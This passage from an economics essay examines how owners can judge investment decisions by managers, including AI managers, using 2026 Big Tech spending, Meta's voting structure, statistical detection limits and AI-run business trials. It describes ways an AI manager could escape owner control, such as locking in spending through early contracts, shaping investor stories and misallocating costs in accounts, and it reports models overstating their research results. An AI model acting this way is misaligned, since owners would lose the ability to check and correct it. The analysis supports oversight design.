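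Signed contracts are better evidence than a growth forecast, because an outsider can check that they exist. The financial journalist 许 reports in *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念* that by the middle of 2026 customers had signed contracts worth almost $1.7 trillion with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, more than double the total a year earlier. But a large part of the increase came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may need to keep raising money to honour their contracts. The rating agency Moody's warned that such a circular arrangement could hide the true level of demand.

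On Alphabet's results call in July, its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that the company would keep investing as long as it saw attractive opportunities. Jensen would have little reason to object, but the statement leaves the company's managers to decide which opportunities are attractive.

Investors disagreed about the answer. The analyst Dan Ives thought the growth of Google Cloud mattered more than slower growth in search advertising. The portfolio manager David Wagner replied, in effect, that the cloud business had done well and "the problem is everything else". Another investor, Jim Lebenthal, called Alphabet's and Amazon's refusal to cut their spending plans the best news of all.

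Some of the disagreement concerned how the companies paid for their investments. Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, and it raised another $41 billion from shares and debt in the third quarter. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quoted, thought investors were punishing Alphabet for building "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash", though he saw no lack of demand for what it was building. In Jensen's theory the firm's own cash is shareholders' money too, but new investors can refuse to provide theirs. Jensen thought growing firms with no free cash flow needed less discipline from debt because they have to keep going back to investors who can examine their plans.

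### What a price fall means

On each of these days, investors were reacting to other news as well as to data centres. Alphabet's search revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%, and the company recorded an $8.7 billion paper loss on its investments in other firms. On the day Meta published its results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over an old privacy scandal. Meta's shares rose that evening and fell the next day, so the reaction looks positive or negative depending on when it is measured.

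Amazon's shares rose almost 10% in late trading after its July results, when it raised its spending plan for the year by $20 billion, to about $220 billion. In October they fell about 7%. The plan was unchanged and the cloud business was growing slightly faster, but Amazon had missed forecasts elsewhere in its business. Investors may have welcomed Microsoft's lower spending as a sign of restraint, but Hood attributed it to late deliveries.

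A share price also reacts to the difference between news and expectations. Suppose investors expect a project that costs 30 to be worth 40, and then learn that it will be worth 34. The firm's value falls by 6, although the project still has an NPV of 4 and the owners should want it. To tell whether investors think a project has a negative NPV, one has to measure the price change when they first hear of it. McConnell and Muscarella came closer to measuring this by studying announcements of new spending. Using many companies also lets unrelated news average out.

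Share prices can't show what investors think of a single small project. After its shares fell, Alphabet was worth about $3.5 trillion, so a 1% movement in its share price was about $35 billion. The effect of a $30 million project would be too small to detect. Share prices can reflect investors' views of a firm's overall investment policy, or of a few enormous projects, but if an AI management spread its spending over thousands of small ones, they would never reveal investors' views of any one of them. The small businesses that Skyfall bought and handed to an AI have no traded shares.

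### Good and bad building programmes with the same cash flow

A firm reports negative free cash flow when it spends more than its operations bring in, and excellent projects can cause this as easily as bad ones. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that a data centre comes into use about two years after work on it starts.

Suppose a firm starts one data centre a year. Each costs 100 and pays its first annual return after three years and its last after twelve. At a 10% cost of capital, each data centre has an NPV of about +27 if the return is 25 a year and about −24 if it is 15. The table shows the programme's cash flow in both cases.

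| Time since first data centre | Good programme | Bad programme |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 | −100 |
| 1 year | −100 | −100 |
| 2 years | −100 | −100 |
| 3 years | −75 | −85 |

The first three payments are identical, so an owner can't tell from the accounts which programme the firm has until it has committed 400. Rapid growth makes this harder. If the firm doubles its spending every year, it spends 800 in the fourth round, and the difference of 10 between good and bad returns is easy to miss. Alphabet's quarterly capital spending, for example, more than doubled in a year.

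By the time the evidence arrives, the firm may have committed its later cash as well. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet had listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. A compulsory payout gives owners cash before new projects can use it, but a supplier with a long purchase contract is paid before the owners. An AI management that wanted to keep investing could sign such contracts early, and a later fall in the share price would not cancel them.

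### How the manager's story gets into the price

Investors learn much of what they know about a firm from its managers. If they believe an overoptimistic forecast, the share price will reflect it, so an owner can't use the price as an independent check on the manager's opinion.

Project C from the earlier example loses 1.2 million on average if the cautious and hopeful estimates are equally likely to be right. If investors also consider them equally likely, the firm's value should fall by that amount when the firm announces the project. If the manager persuades them that the hopeful estimate has a 70% chance of being right, the value should rise by about 0.7 million, even though the project is the same. An owner who started out undecided might take the rise as independent support and approve the project.

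Investors who know the manager's bias will discount the forecast, as careful owners do. They have a stronger reason than most people to be right, since they lose money if they overpay. But how much they can find out for themselves varies a lot. Investors in oil companies could look at the oil price, and investors in cloud companies can look at what customers pay for computing. Meta's data centres mostly serve its own products, which may make the return on them harder for investors to value.

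An AI manager could make the problem worse by answering every analyst's questions at length. If the analysts used AI systems with similar training to read the answers, those systems might share the manager's mistakes, as similar AI judges on a panel share each other's. Scoring the AI manager on the share price would give it a direct reason to make the company's story more appealing to investors.

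Share prices can also fail to warn owners about a bad project because investors expect owners to act on the warning. Suppose investors are certain that a project would lose 6 million and that the owners will cancel any project that lowers the share price. They then expect the project to be cancelled, so the price doesn't fall and the owners let the project go ahead. Prices are therefore most informative about projects that owners won't cancel in response to them. Owners can partly avoid this problem by treating a price fall as a reason to investigate, because investors then can't be sure the project will be cancelled.

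### A founder with most of the votes

A price fall disciplines managers only if someone can act on it. At Meta, founder Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of the company but has about 60.6% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can elect every director himself (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). A buyer like the one in the oil example, who profits by purchasing a badly run company and changing its policy, couldn't do that at Meta unless Zuckerberg agreed to sell.

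In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it can sell to raise money or use to pay staff from January 2027. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) records that seven Zuckerberg holding companies, which together hold about 56.1% of the votes, approved the change in writing. The law required no other shareholder's approval, and the company held no meeting. A committee of independent directors had recommended the plan after months of negotiation with Zuckerberg, and at one point its members had discussed resigning.

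In May, Meta's management showed the board three scenarios that implied raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). If Meta sells shares after a 7% fall in their price, it has to sell about 7.5% more of them to raise the same amount. Selling more ordinary shares would also reduce Zuckerberg's share of the votes a little faster, but selling more of the new shares would not affect it.

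The new shares also remove one of his reasons to pay out cash. Meta used to buy back shares to offset those it gave to employees, which helped raise his share of the votes from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. It spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 but has bought none for four quarters. In future it can pay employees in non-voting shares, so his control no longer depends on buybacks.

Share prices still matter to him. He loses about 13 cents of every dollar Meta wastes, far more than most chief executives would. Investors can refuse to buy new shares or demand a low price, which could slow the spending once Meta runs through its $82 billion in cash and securities. But if he sincerely believes investors are wrong, he will see the low price as a temporary mistake and keep spending.

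An AI managing a company would have no votes unless someone gave it some. If shareholders were scattered, they could respond to a fall in the share price by replacing the AI or accepting a takeover. If a founder controlled the company and trusted the AI, other investors would have to persuade the founder to do either, and the founder might hear the AI's explanation of the fall first.

### Reviews after completion

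Owners can wait and measure what a project earned instead of asking investors what it will earn. In a review after completion, the firm compares the project's costs and income with the forecast that won it approval. A manager who expects such a review has a reason to forecast carefully, and the reviewer needs to know much less about the business than the person who chose the project.

An investment's results can take many years to appear. A data centre that takes two years to build needs several more before anyone can judge its return. An owner who uses an AI manager may replace the system many times in that period, so the results would reflect the decisions of a version no longer in use. If the current version has learned from the old one's mistakes, that record understates how good its decisions are, but it could also have new faults that the record does not show.

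Because of luck, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the manager's estimates are right, especially for a speculative venture. Suppose the owners think Project C is equally likely to have a 5% or a 7% chance of success, and it fails. Failure was likely in both cases, so their confidence in the 7% estimate should fall only from 50% to about 49.5%. Even if it succeeds, their confidence should rise only to about 58%, still less than the 62.5% they would need to fund another project like it.

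Project B's results provide a little more evidence about which growth estimate is right, but slowly. The project yields 2.7 million in its first year on either estimate. In the sixth year it yields about 2.98 million if growth is 2% and 2.7 million if there is none, a difference that one good or bad year could easily hide.

Managers can also influence what counts as success. By mid-2026, Meta's AI advertising tools were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $75 billion a year, according to 许. This figure includes sales to advertisers who would have bought ads anyway, so it can't be the return on AI spending. Murugaboopathy and Dogra note that companies do not consistently disclose how much they invest in AI, so the cost is uncertain too.

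A firm can limit this by recording, before the project starts, what it will measure, when it will measure it, and what it expects would happen without the project. Someone other than the manager should take the measurements. If an AI manager keeps the accounts, it could charge a favoured project's costs to another division, so the reviewer also needs bank records and invoices from outside the system.

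### How many projects it takes

Looking at many projects together reduces the effect of luck. Suppose the returns on a firm's projects average 5 percentage points less than the cost of capital, with a standard deviation of 40 points. The spread is wide because some projects fail completely and others double their money.

The average return of *n* independent projects has a standard deviation of 40/√*n*. By the usual 95% standard, an observed shortfall is significant if it is at least 1.96 times that figure, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap so large. For a shortfall of 5 points to reach this standard, the firm needs

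*n* = (1.96 × 40/5)² ≈ 246 projects.

A firm that completes ten large projects a year would take almost 25 years to complete that many projects. Even then, the owners would have only about an even chance of a statistically significant result, because the observed shortfall could by chance be smaller than the true one. They would need about 503 projects for an 80% chance.

Larger failings are much easier to detect.

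| True average shortfall (percentage points) | Projects for an even chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,537 |
| 5 | 246 |
| 10 | 62 |
| 20 | 16 |

In this table, a manager who overestimates slightly but consistently is far harder to judge than the oil companies that found 75 cents of value for each dollar they spent.

Owners can act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance. If 50 projects show an average shortfall of 5 points, the result is well short of significance, but an owner who began with no opinion should now be about 81% sure that projects of this kind earn less than the cost of capital. That is a good reason to ask the manager to pay out more cash. The 95% standard protects against unfairly accusing a good manager but gives no special protection against leaving money with a bad one.

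### A thousand small projects

An AI management could make this kind of judgement much easier by running many small projects with quick results, such as changes to prices or advertisements. If it completed 1,000 independent projects in a year, with the same spread of returns, their average return would have a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points, so a shortfall of 5 points would be clear within the year.

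The projects have to be independent, though, and those of a single AI system may not be. A recession could hurt all of them at once. So could a mistaken belief about customers that the system applied everywhere. If any two projects' returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

40 × √[(1 − ρ)/*n* + ρ].

Adding projects shrinks the first term inside the brackets but leaves the second unchanged. Very small correlations are enough to cause trouble.

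| Correlation between projects | Projects needed to detect a shortfall of 5 points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 246 |
| 0.002 | 483 |
| 0.004 | Nearly 15,000 |
| 0.005 | No number is enough |

If project returns have a correlation of 0.005, some shared influence typically moves them all up or down by about 2.8 points. The owners then can't tell a real shortfall of 5 points from a bad year, however many projects they count. With a correlation of 0.05, a thousand projects contain about as much information as 20 independent ones.

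More years of results would help if luck is independent from year to year. With a very large number of projects, the owners need about three years of results if the correlation is 0.01 and about 13 if it is 0.05. At the higher correlation, most of the advantage of running small projects is gone.

Owners can also compare the AI's projects with something exposed to the same outside events. If the system changes prices in a randomly chosen half of a firm's shops, a recession affects both halves, so the difference between their results shows the effect of the change. This comparison removes shared bad luck from outside the firm but still reveals mistakes the system repeats across shops, which are what the owners want to find. They may find such a mistake only after it has lost them money in several hundred shops.

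Good results on small projects might not carry over to large ones. An AI management that is excellent at setting prices has had a thousand chances to learn from the results, but it may have had none with factories. If the owners let it build a factory because of its pricing record, they would again have to judge a single project.

### AI systems with real money

AI systems have run real businesses in only a few trials, but these show how much owners can learn from results. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, gave customers generous discounts and sold metal cubes for less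 than it had paid.

People could see that the shop was doing badly without any special knowledge. The products sold within days, the costs were on receipts, and Anthropic could read everything the system wrote. Those conditions are nearly ideal for judging a manager by results.

In a second phase, reported in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the business with better tools for tracking stock and customers, and it opened branches in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic had also added an AI chief executive to impose discipline on the AI shopkeeper, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspected that the business had improved despite the chief executive. An owner who saw only the profits would probably have given the chief executive some of the credit, because profits were improving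 when it arrived.

Another version of the shop, in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, ended up more than $1,000 in debt after journalists persuaded its manager to give away goods. This is a different danger from a manager that persuades its owners. The models were also much weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so the losses are poor evidence of how a current system would perform.

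Skyfall's three businesses are a more recent trial with larger stakes, but their published results mainly cover revenue, which can rise while the owners lose money. With only three businesses, if returns varied as much as those in the calculation above, an average shortfall would have to exceed about 45 percentage points to be statistically significant.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested something closer to an investment in research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. Each model spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not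 fully solve the problem.

Epoch could see the overstatement because it measured the models' methods itself and had the human result for comparison. An owner who received only the write-ups would have thought the money was better spent than it was, whether or not the overstatement was deliberate.

Owners could copy this arrangement by occasionally giving an AI management a problem whose answer they already know and comparing its report with the truth. It is hard to find a problem whose answer the AI management doesn't also know. Epoch's newer models had already learned of the method, and an AI management that reads all of a firm's records would know the outcome of most of the firm's past projects.
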